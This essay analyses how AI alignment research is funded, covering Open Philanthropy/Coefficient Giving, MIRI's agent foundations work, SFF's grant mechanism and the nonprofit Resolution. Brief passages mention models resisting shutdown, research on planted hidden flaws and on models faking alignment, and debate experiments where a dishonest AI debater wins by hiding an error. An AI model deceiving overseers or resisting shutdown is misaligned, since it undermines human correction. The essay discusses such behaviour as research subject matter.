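Berger acknowledged in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety and was catching up. The main reasons he gave were that it had struggled to hire senior people who could judge technical work and that the results of its earlier technical grants had disappointed it. On the second point, he thought it had been too slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more productive. Once models could show behaviour such as resisting shutdown, researchers could test predictions about dangerous AI on real systems and try remedies.

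The hiring problem shows how much can depend on one person. Ajeya Cotra, who managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy could not find an experienced outsider to replace her, so Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. Favaloro confirmed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding. He also said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

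Both things can be true, and each may have partly caused the other. People seldom assemble a team and a detailed plan for a funder that rarely replies. A funder that sees few such teams then has less reason to hire someone to assess them. AISTOF, the small fund that JueYan Zhang runs, was already making technical grants at the time, and Coefficient Giving later said it was glad of that.

Under Favaloro, the team opened a call for technical research in early 2025 with at least $40 million to give away. Berger said at the time that it was still an open question whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster on AI risk. A year earlier, he had planned to roughly double spending on all global catastrophic risks over the next few years. Instead, commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone are set to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

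Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for this in September 2026. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, partly because AI agents that write software were spreading and AI companies' revenue was growing rapidly. Coefficient also expects new donors to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use those donors' money well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it argues that money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

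Coefficient has therefore encouraged its strongest grantees to make more ambitious plans, with larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for staff. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also begun looking for people, especially at AI companies, who might start new organisations.

Open Philanthropy has counted on new money before. In 2022 it expected a great deal from other donors, and it lowered its standards for grants as a result. Berger's example is Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped to buy as a venue for workshops and conferences. After FTX collapsed, the grant no longer met its bar, and it asked the owner to sell. Berger did not think that this alone made the purchase a mistake, because a funder that never regrets a grant when expected money halves was probably too cautious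 before. Coefficient now says that nobody knows how much new money will come, or when. If a forecast is wrong, a funder can recover some of its money by selling a building, but it can't recover what it has spent on a laboratory's staff.

### The cost of growing and shrinking again

Suppose a laboratory hires ten more researchers, each of whom needs six months to become useful. After two years the funder loses interest, and the laboratory dismisses the ten with three months' pay each. It has paid 22.5 years' salary (20 for work and 2.5 for severance) and received 15 useful years, so each useful year cost 1.5 years' salary. Had the ten stayed for eight years, each useful year would have cost less than 1.1 years' salary.

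On these numbers, temporary growth is expensive but worth having if the work is valuable enough. If powerful AI is only a few years away, two years of extra research now may be worth far more than the same research later. But if the ten new researchers started projects that needed four years, they might leave little behind except notes. A laboratory that doubts its funding will last can protect itself by giving new staff short projects, but then the extra money does nothing for long-horizon research.

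Higher salaries are harder to undo. Suppose the same laboratory originally spent $200,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, or $4 million for 20 people. During the boom it raises this to $300,000 per researcher to keep up with AI companies. If its budget later returns to $4 million and nobody accepts a pay cut, it can afford only 13 people instead of 20. Extra computing is safer to buy because a laboratory can usually rent less of it the following year.

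The timing of the current expansion adds to the risk. Coefficient made a large share of its 2026 commitments in August, and two- or three-year grants from that month will end in 2028 or 2029. If its priorities change around then, many groups will be looking for other funders and many researchers will be looking for other jobs in the same few months. Spreading the end dates over several years would help, but some groups would get shorter grants than others.

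Such a reversal would not be unusual in this field. A four-year alignment project that began in early 2022 would have gone through the FTX boom, the pause that followed, the lean year that Barnes described and the start of the current expansion, even if the research had stayed equally promising throughout.

### Changing priorities under one employer

Bell Labs also changed its priorities, sometimes drastically, as when its military work shrank in the early 1970s and again after the 1984 breakup. These changes could end projects, and some scientists surely hated their new assignments, but scientists usually kept their jobs.

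An alignment funder that changes its priorities cannot reassign researchers. If it comes to prefer evaluations to interpretability, it stops funding one organisation and starts funding another, and the researchers have to arrange their own moves between the two. They may lose their shared equipment, code and habits of working together when they move.

Independent groups have one advantage over a department at Bell Labs, because they can apply to another funder when the first one withdraws. Goldstein's group found a second funder after FTX failed, whereas a Bell physicist whose managers had lost interest in a project could hardly ask another telephone company to pay for it. But the second funder needs spare money and staff to read the application, and Open Philanthropy was short of both in late 2022.

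## Does reliance on one funder narrow the research?

A single funder need not make research narrow. Bell Labs also had only one, and its research ranged from astrophysics to psychology. Breadth depends on who chooses the projects. At Bell Labs, research managers chose them, so a physicist with a strange idea had to persuade a department head, who knew the field, but never the telephone company.

A dominant grant-maker supplies the money and chooses who gets it. Only general support leaves the choice of projects to the director. Coefficient Giving needs few people to distribute its money. In May 2026, it told applicants for its grant-making jobs that a new hire would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, between 10 and 33 people could distribute $1 billion in a year.

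### Where unusual ideas could drop out

The funder may turn a proposal down. Suppose an unusual proposal has a probability p of persuading any one funder, and n funders judge it independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each funder independently has a 20 percent chance of approving a proposal, the chance that at least one approves it is 20 percent with one funder, 49 percent with three and 67 percent with five. Alignment researchers can apply to several funders, but Coefficient gave about 72 percent of the money in 2025, so a smaller funder's grant may pay for one researcher where Coefficient's would pay for a laboratory. There is good evidence that Coefficient favors some kinds of research over others. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it published its reasons for limiting one theoretical group's grant in 2016 and publicly ranked research topics in 2025.

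Researchers may also propose only what they think the funder wants. Those who need a salary next year have a strong reason to do this, and the ideas they never submit leave no record. Funders' published preferences show what applicants knew the funders wanted, but nobody appears to have compared applicants' proposals with the research they would have chosen freely.

Some groups may never form, because a would-be founder who expects to be refused funding can take a job at an AI company instead. Coefficient wrote in May 2026 that it had received no good applications to fill some critical gaps. That could mean that few people were able to fill them, or that qualified people had stopped expecting support.

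Finally, several donors may take the same advice. Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025 and counted dozens by May 2026, some with billions of dollars to give. If three donors all follow one adviser, the 49 percent chance in the example falls back to 20 percent. But advice can also broaden the range of groups that get funded. Coefficient tailors its recommendations to each donor, and some are for groups that Good Ventures has declined to fund. Longview and AISTOF advise donors independently, and Coefficient has written that other funders could very likely find good opportunities it had missed. The evidence shows that many donors share an adviser, but it doesn't show that they fund the same research.

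### A sceptical review of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 under another name and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. It mainly studied agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how to make a highly capable reasoning system reliable. One problem was how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it doesn't have time to prove. Another was how it could reason about systems as capable as itself.

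Open Philanthropy found this work hard to judge, and in 2016 it made an unusual effort to evaluate it. MIRI submitted five recent results, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers reviewed the papers. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

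With one exception, the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Coefficient now plans for roughly that case, which makes the objection more relevant today.

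Open Philanthropy acknowledged weaknesses in the review. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Few people had both the right background and enough distance from MIRI to review its work.

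Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). Part of the case for giving anything was that the field benefits from people who look for ways standard approaches could fail, and that MIRI's research was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources. The dominant funder was deliberately supporting a variety of approaches, though with a third of the annual amount it had considered.

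Open Philanthropy then more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI because of one favourable review, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017), a highly regarded machine learning researcher had been very positive about MIRI's work on logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained unconvinced, but the funder now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

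| Year | Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2019, in addition to the 2017 grant | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.9 million |

Open Philanthropy says a committee's combined judgements determined the size of the last two grants. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover about 60 percent of its budget for two years. Open Philanthropy's caution in 2016 therefore cost MIRI about $1 million over roughly a year, which might have funded the work of several researchers. That was a real loss for a group spending about $2 million a year, but by 2019 MIRI was receiving more each year than the amount Open Philanthropy had first refused to give.

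MIRI also had other donors. In its 2016 fundraiser, 251 people gave a total of $589,248, according to MIRI. In 2021 a cryptocurrency investor gave it $15.6 million, as MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported. That was more than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the investor's gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, separately gave $4.4 million. Few alignment groups have had such a long funding horizon or depended so little on their largest institutional funder.

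### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI began to abandon its research while it was well funded. In 2017 it had started a second programme, mostly unpublished, to find a basis for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through repeated small adjustments. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the programme had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and skipped its winter fundraiser partly because support was already strong.

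MIRI's leaders then came to doubt that anyone's alignment research would succeed in time, while the public reaction to ChatGPT made them more hopeful about government action. In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (Bourgon 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). The aim was an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time (Stewart 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*). One staff member dissented in Bourgon's announcement, arguing that MIRI's advantage in the longer term lay in research.

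The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had become increasingly pessimistic that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the team under its legal umbrella as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against it. Six months later, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it could have kept paying the team.

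MIRI's own judgement therefore explains the closure much better than a loss of funding does. That judgement may have been wrong. In a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to discussions of AI agents. But Open Philanthropy did not make the decision. The researchers depended on one employer, and it was enough for that employer's leaders to lose confidence for the team to end.

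Funders mattered more once the researchers had left MIRI. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote that he had been out of work for over a month, and that the decision process, then grant applications and job-hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he asked readers to support him through Patreon, a site for small monthly payments, which he preferred to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. He planned to continue much the same research, on when an AI system that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe.

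A supporter commented under the newsletter from MIRI (2024) that a new network, AFFINE, had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former members and had received only fairly small amounts. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy also considered them. If the comment is right, Open Philanthropy's taste can't fully explain why they received so little, because SFF is a separate funder with its own reviewers. Other funders may have shared MIRI's doubts, or had too little money for research that takes many years to produce results.

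MIRI itself now has plenty of money. In 2026 it received $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts and its latest fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. At the end of 2025 it still supported a small amount of alignment research, but most of its plans were for communication and governance.

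### What the 2025 call invited

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its roughly $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025. It marked its favourites. It also marked areas where it would set a high bar, and advised applicants considering several topics to avoid those areas.

| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and making them more robust | 5 | 4 | 0 |
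| Studying sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deception | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Seeing what happens inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled ways to predict behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** | **3** |

Most of the starred topics involve experiments on existing language models. In one, researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model and check whether standard safety training removes it. In another, they study what makes a model pretend to share its trainers' aims. The areas with a high bar are new designs for more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

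Open Philanthropy set a high bar for new approaches even though it also wrote that there was an important possibility that no current approach would work on superintelligent systems. It may have had good reason, since a reviewer can judge a proposed experiment partly by its design but has much less to go on with a proposal for a new theory, and an open call might attract hundreds of weak ones. Even so, MIRI's 2017 programme, which included a search for new foundations, would probably have faced the same high bar.

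The call did include theory, such as an unmarked area on the mathematical study of why models generalise well or badly. Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund some work outside the 21 areas. It conceded that fundamental research can take decades to become useful, but thought such work could still matter if AI progress slowed or if AI assistants could finish what people had started.

Open Philanthropy said that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank their importance to the field. This is reasonable for a funder that wants to avoid mistakes, and less of a problem if other funders know different subjects. But when one funder supplies most of the money, its staff's expertise also affects which subjects can grow. The 2024 shift towards evaluations suggests that such preferences can quickly change the mix of grants.

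### When one enthusiast is enough

SFF tries to preserve differences of opinion among its recommenders. It gives each one a notional share of the money. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how that value falls as the grant grows. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend their shares on whatever they value most at that point. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender and can adjust the result. The fund designed this method to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes.

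Suppose three recommenders, with $1 million each, score two applicants out of ten:

| | First recommender | Second recommender | Third recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional project | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Unusual project | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |

Suppose three recommenders have $3 million to give, and an unusual project has one enthusiast among them but a lower average rating than a conventional project. A committee that funds the project with the highest average gives all $3 million to the conventional one. If each recommender controls $1 million instead, the unusual project gets $1 million from its enthusiast. This protects unusual ideas, but it also funds more bad ones, because the enthusiast may be wrong.

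SFF also shows that a funder can let other people choose the grants. Moskovitz supplied nearly half the money in the fund's main 2026 round, but applicants had to convince its recommenders, who did not work for Coefficient. His money can therefore support ideas that Coefficient's staff would reject.

This adds only limited variety. In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations across all its causes, an average of about $385,000 each, enough to pay a couple of researchers for a year. Recommenders typically spend only a month or two on a round. Replying to comments on the May 2026 post, a Coefficient employee noted that many of the groups in SFF's latest round were already Coefficient grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made the same choices.

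### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient has a different explanation for why good work goes unfunded. It believes there is plenty of money but too few people to find, assess and start projects. In the May post it wrote that hiring one fewer grant-maker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. It had often hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

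One commenter, who sometimes serves as an SFF recommender, doubted this. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary reviewers distribute millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if that approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

The employee gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might be trying to avoid relying on Coefficient, or its extra projects might be useful but fall below Coefficient's bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to investigate its renewal. The last two reasons come from a lack of staff, but the bar reflects Coefficient's judgement, and a group's reluctance to take more from Coefficient results from the concentration of funding. Open Philanthropy also warned in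 2024 that it would raise its bar for grants that made demands on Good Ventures' limited attention.

A shortage of grant-makers can narrow the research. A small staff will understand fewer subjects, and the 2025 call leaned towards subjects the evaluators already knew. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had money for outside reviewers but had trouble finding anyone qualified to assess one of MIRI's papers. Hiring more people would help most if they knew different fields, because more specialists in testing language models would speed up decisions but wouldn't help in judging a new mathematical theory.

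Coefficient also relies less on applications to find projects than it used to. Its staff increasingly identify a gap, outline an organisation to fill it and recruit a founder. Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to make time for this. The change lets staff start work that nobody had proposed, but it also gives them more control over what that work will be and gives outsiders fewer chances to propose ideas the staff hadn't considered.

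Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's public search for founders, partly restores that route. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Coefficient is also recruiting talent scouts and holding pitch days. It has published a list of initiatives it wants to see, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* allows founders to pitch other ideas.

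| Stage | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an idea | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Launching an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Expanding | $20 million to over $200 million | not stated |

Founders may pay competitive salaries and can apply for the next stage after as little as three months if the work is going well. This should help people who want to build an auditing firm or a monitoring tool, but a mathematician with a ten-year problem may have little to show by the first renewal. Coefficient warns that it may not answer every submission, and it automatically rejects those that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. It acknowledges that founders will get limited feedback on their progress and that experts disagree about the field's basic assumptions, so it is important that people with different assumptions judge the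 pitches.

### How to tell a narrow funder from an overstretched one

For each of the 21 areas in the 2025 call, Coefficient could publish how many people applied, how many it funded and how long it took to decide. These figures would help show whether the main problem was too few staff or the staff's tastes. A shortage of staff should have left good proposals on every subject waiting or unread, while the staff's tastes should have concentrated refusals in the less favoured areas, even among proposals of similar quality.

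Coefficient's own quality scores could not settle this, because they would reflect the same tastes. Outside reviewers, including people who work on the less favoured subjects, could judge a sample of refused proposals without knowing which topics Coefficient had starred. If they would have funded 10 of 100 refused proposals on starred topics and 30 of 100 on the others, that would suggest the funder was missing good work it did not understand. Similar rates would point away from topic bias, though the outside reviewers might still overlook the same unusual ideas as Coefficient's reviewers.

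Another test is what happens to grants if Coefficient doubles its technical team. If they grow in every area, lack of time was probably the main limit. If the new money goes almost entirely to its existing favourites, its own preferences or a lack of founders is a better explanation. Project Tailwind could help distinguish preference from a lack of founders by publishing how many strong pitches came from outside its list and how many of those it funded.

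Proposals that nobody wrote are harder to study. A researcher could survey applicants anonymously about what they would work on with five years of general support, and compare the answers with the proposals they submitted. A large difference would be evidence that applicants were shaping their research to fit the funder. Researchers who had already left for AI companies would need a separate survey, since many may never have applied for a grant.

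## Can a very large grant make up for a short horizon?

A large enough grant can support a laboratory for many years. If a researcher costs $450,000 a year in pay and overheads, $160 million would fund a laboratory of 20 researchers for almost 18 years, longer than any grant described so far. In July 2026 an alignment nonprofit called Resolution announced a grant of exactly that size from Coefficient Giving. It plans to spend the money much faster, because it thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years, and it wants to speed research up.

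### A grant arranged in six weeks

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and had earlier worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. In June 2026 he started Resolution with the leaders of Timaeus and with Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. One of the Timaeus leaders, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders launched the organisation as Sequent and renamed it two weeks later.

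The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Coefficient alone offered more. Resolution says the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant slightly exceeds the $157 million Coefficient put into technical safety research in all of 2025.

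The grant has a base of $108 million. Another $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on successful hiring and the need for computing. Coefficient is initially the only funder. A small part of the base is for regranting to outside alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on.

Resolution's announcement does not give the grant's length. Coefficient Giving's September post gave the terms of Redwood's and Epoch's grants but not Resolution's, and neither Coefficient nor Resolution appears to have published the length since. There also seems to have been no news of further funding. The latest staffing report is from the summer, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* carried an advertisement for a chief operating officer at Resolution. Resolution then had nearly 30 staff, and the new officer's duties would include raising roughly ten times as much money.

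Tying money to hiring harms ambitious research less than tying it to results. A director whose first idea fails can still recruit well and collect the $52 million, so the hiring condition gives nobody a reason to prefer a safe method. The next round of fundraising may create one, because Resolution plans to seek larger sums from several sources once it can demonstrate success with partly automated research. This resembles the early review in Manso's model, which favours known methods. A research area that needs five years to show any results will not help much in raising that money.

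### What Resolution wants to find out

AI companies mostly check alignment by experiment. They train a model, test it, and correct the faults they find. Irving objects that all this evidence comes from systems people can still supervise, and the methods may fail on systems they cannot. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behaviour under test will continue in situations nobody could test. It hopes for partial results from several areas rather than a full proof, and says that work in all of them could fail.

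One of these areas is learning theory, the mathematics of what a model picks up during training and when. Timaeus had worked on a branch called singular learning theory, which describes how learning systems move between simpler and more complex solutions. If researchers could tell when in training a model's later behaviour gets settled, they would know when to step in, though they would still need to know what to teach it.

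Scalable oversight is meant to supply that. It aims to judge AI work that is too difficult for a person to check unaided. In debate, a method Irving helped to invent, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. If a lie is harder to defend than the truth, as proponents hope, training the systems to win should also train them to be honest.

Beth Barnes tested this with people at OpenAI some years ago, Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast. Her debaters argued over physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found several tricks that let the dishonest debater win and changed the rules to stop each one, until she found one she could not stop. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw, and the dishonest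 one could ask why nobody could point to it. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight could have the same problem.

Researchers in a third area, heuristic arguments, try to estimate how a model will behave by reasoning about its internal workings. This matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. A company that tests it on 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A sound method for estimating the probability from the model's structure would work even if the disaster never occurred in testing.

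Resolution is also interested in personas, the clusters of traits that models absorb from human writing. Irving cites an experiment in which Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise dictators. Nobody has a good theory of why such traits occur together, or of whether good ones would stay together in a much more capable system. Resolution also lists agent foundations, the subject that MIRI's team had to leave in 2024, and invites researchers to propose areas it has missed.

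Trying several things at once improves the odds. If six areas each had an independent 10 percent chance of producing something decisive, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 47 percent. But the areas are not fully independent. Resolution is relying on automated research to make all of them fast enough, so they will all be slow if automation works less well than hoped.

### Why one large organisation, and why outside the companies

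Small groups already work on most of these subjects, but some share their findings only about every six months. If superintelligence is three years away, that leaves time for about six exchanges. People who work in the same building can share theirs every day. Resolution gives its own origins as an example. Timaeus had ideas about when to intervene in training, and the institute's team had ideas about what to teach.

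A large organisation can also get access to the best AI models more easily. Companies now hold back some of their most advanced systems for long periods, and may refuse to share them with outsiders who cannot keep them secure. A large organisation can pay for good security once and use it for every research area, while a group of five people probably can't afford it. Resolution adds, "more crassly", that a large organisation is an easier target for large donations.

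The founders could have had most of this by joining an AI company. They stayed outside partly because they may find that alignment is harder than the companies believe, and outsiders can more easily say so publicly. They also think safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that people who join to try something else get drawn into urgent work on the next model.

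Resolution could narrow in the same way, so it plans a federated structure to prevent this. A handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, will each choose a research direction, hire their own team and shape its culture. This is close to how Bell Labs' research managers worked. But one employer's leaders could still lose faith in a subject, which is what ended MIRI's agent foundations team. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would not cut the other areas to fund a favourite even if time looked very short, because extra computing brings diminishing returns and because timelines will probably stay in dispute until the end. He also said that Resolution should not dismiss people without warning. Nobody has yet had to act on these good intentions.

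The field gains fewer researchers than Resolution's headcount suggests. Many of its first staff were already working on alignment at Timaeus or the institute, and two employers have partly merged. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be taking them from other new groups. It does not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so other organisations will have to train new researchers.

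### The cost of a researcher

The grant has no published term, so the annual budget has to be estimated. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff two years after its launch. Suppose it starts with 30 people, grows steadily for two years and then stays the same size. If it reaches only 40, it may not receive the conditional money, so the table pairs slow hiring with the base grant and fast hiring with the whole grant.

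| How long the money lasts | $108 million, growing to 40 people | $160 million, growing to 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.54 million per person per year | $1.45 million |
| 3 years | $0.98 million | $0.84 million |
| 5 years | $0.57 million | $0.46 million |

Bell Labs' 1982 budget was about $7 billion in today's money, or $280,000 for each of its roughly 25,000 employees. Over three years, Resolution would have three to three and a half times as much per person. But most of those employees designed telephone equipment, so the research departments are a fairer comparison. They had about $700 million in today's money for 1,200 researchers, or about $580,000 each. That figure is a little too high because part of the money went to research elsewhere in the Labs. Resolution would have about one and a half times that amount per person.

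Much of the difference is computing. Resolution wants to buy large amounts of time on AI models that write code and attempt proofs, and processors for small and medium-sized experiments. At the $450,000 per person assumed earlier, staff would take about half of the money over three years, leaving $58 million to $75 million for computing, regranting and everything else. Staff could cost more than that, because Resolution says it will pay well above the usual nonprofit rates, though it will not match the shares that AI companies offer.

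The same calculation suggests how long the grant can last. Supporting 80 people for five years would leave only $2.5 million of the $160 million for computing, which is too little for an organisation built around automation, so the grant is more likely to last closer to three years. But unlike a laboratory that spends its whole budget on salaries, Resolution could cut its spending without losing researchers. If Coefficient lost interest after two years, Resolution could stop buying computing and use the remaining money to keep its researchers, provided that the terms of the grant allow this.

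### More money than Bell, with less behind it

Resolution is better funded than Bell Labs was, and it has much of the freedom that Bell's managers enjoyed. Neither Resolution nor Coefficient has said whether the grant is general support, but Resolution describes its research areas as open and expects them to depend on which directors join. It can also use its regranting budget to fund an outside idea without asking Coefficient first.

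Resolution's money is far less predictable than Bell Labs' was. Bell's scientists had seen funding arrive every year for decades, whereas Resolution has had one grant. All of it comes from Coefficient, which can decline to renew, and a third of it depends on conditions. Resolution also hopes to need much more. With 80 staff and heavy use of computing, it could soon be spending over $50 million a year, which only a few donors could replace. A group of ten people that lost Coefficient's funding could try SFF, whose main round in 2026 gave $63 million in total. Growing so fast has therefore made Resolution more dependent on Coefficient.

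The remaining property of the telephone money was that its payer gained from the results. AI companies would gain from a method that reliably aligned their systems, and Resolution hopes they will adopt what it finds, but they are not paying for the research. That may be an advantage, because an AI company has much less reason to want a proof that its training method cannot work than AT&T had to want a better switch. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate such negative results, as mathematicians do when they show why a class of methods cannot solve a famous problem. A donor with no product to sell can more easily fund that work. Resolution mentions the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic as possible future sources, but their money could make it harder to publish bad news about OpenAI or Anthropic.

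### Ten years of theory in three

In the interview, which Tom Reed recorded on June 29, Irving said he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. He said it could take ten, and he hoped it would. If alignment needed decades of deep theory, he said, that would be "very rough". He hoped the necessary mathematics would be fairly shallow. Few people have worked on the subject, the study of personas is only a year or two old, and someone who found the right definitions might make real progress in six months or a year.

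Resolution is also relying on automation to help make up for the short horizon. AI models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs, so Resolution expects theory to be easier to automate than much experimental work. It plans to discard theories that predict the wrong results and experimental tricks that no theory explains, which should leave people with fewer false leads to read through.

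How far this can shorten a project depends on the part that stays slow. Let T be the time a project would take people alone, f the fraction of that time that AI can take over, and s how many times faster the AI does it. The project then takes

(1 − f) × T + f × T / s

Proofs, code and experiments might take up 70 percent of a ten-year project. If AI does them 20 times faster, they take about four months, but the human part still takes three years. Making the AI even faster could save at most those four months. If AI could do 90 percent of the work at the same speed, the whole project would take less than a year and a half.

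So the answer depends on how much of the work is of the slow kind. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that researchers learn through long experience to judge what is worth trying, and that current models have less of this judgement than the best people. It is hiring senior theorists to supply it. Each would decide what to attempt and let AI models expand the conjectures, look for proofs and run numerical checks. Resolution plans to start with something like ordinary programming with AI assistants, in which people and models slowly build one large body of work together.

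### Unfinished work as instructions for AI

Other laboratories could leave a long project unfinished and still hope that it will be useful. Vladimir Nesov (2025) made this argument in a short LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. If AI systems become able to do alignment research, someone will have to tell them what to work on. If people have already partly worked out a subject, they can give the AI definitions, known difficulties and half-built theories to start from. Without that earlier work, they must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters, which they have least reason to trust. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory could therefore be valuable, and the better people understand it, the better they can guide the AI and check the direction of its research.

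Nesov had subjects like agent foundations in mind. Interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted models may be useful soon anyway, so the case for them does not depend on his argument. His argument is meant to hold even for someone who is sure that AI progress will be fast.

A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that some thought is better than none but put the loss of value at "probably a factor of 10". His main concern was that, if only months or a few years remain, work on decision theory would take time away from monitoring the systems that companies are about to release, making current models behave better, or working on policy. He also worried that a mistaken theory could do harm by sending AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists would naturally like an argument for carrying on as before.

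The two positions are closer than they look, and simple arithmetic shows what separates them. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that powerful AI arrives before people can finish a long project. If a tenth of the project's value survives being handed over to AI, its expected value is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

of what it would be worth with unlimited time. Most of that, 0.30 of the 0.37, comes from the case in which progress is slow and people finish the work themselves. If half the value survives, the total is 0.65, and more than half of it comes from the handover. So with Charbel-Raphaël's figure, long-horizon research can still be worth funding, but mainly as insurance against slow progress. Nesov's argument carries the case only if a good deal of value survives, and nobody has measured how much does.

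A funder could measure some of this by giving AI models a half-finished theory from a few years ago, whose later development the models had not seen, and comparing their progress with that of models given only the original question. If the half-finished theory made little difference, a funder facing short timelines should prefer safeguards it can use now.

Whether AIs that do research ever pick up an unfinished agenda also depends on who controls them. Nikola Jurkovic replied that if an AI company's leaders do not respect a subject, they are unlikely to assign their AI workforce to it, so human researchers should care about the subject's credibility as well as progress. He suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought the companies' opinions would hardly matter, because several companies compete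 and outsiders could rent models nearly as good as the best. Others answered that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or withhold models that had become dangerous in the wrong hands.

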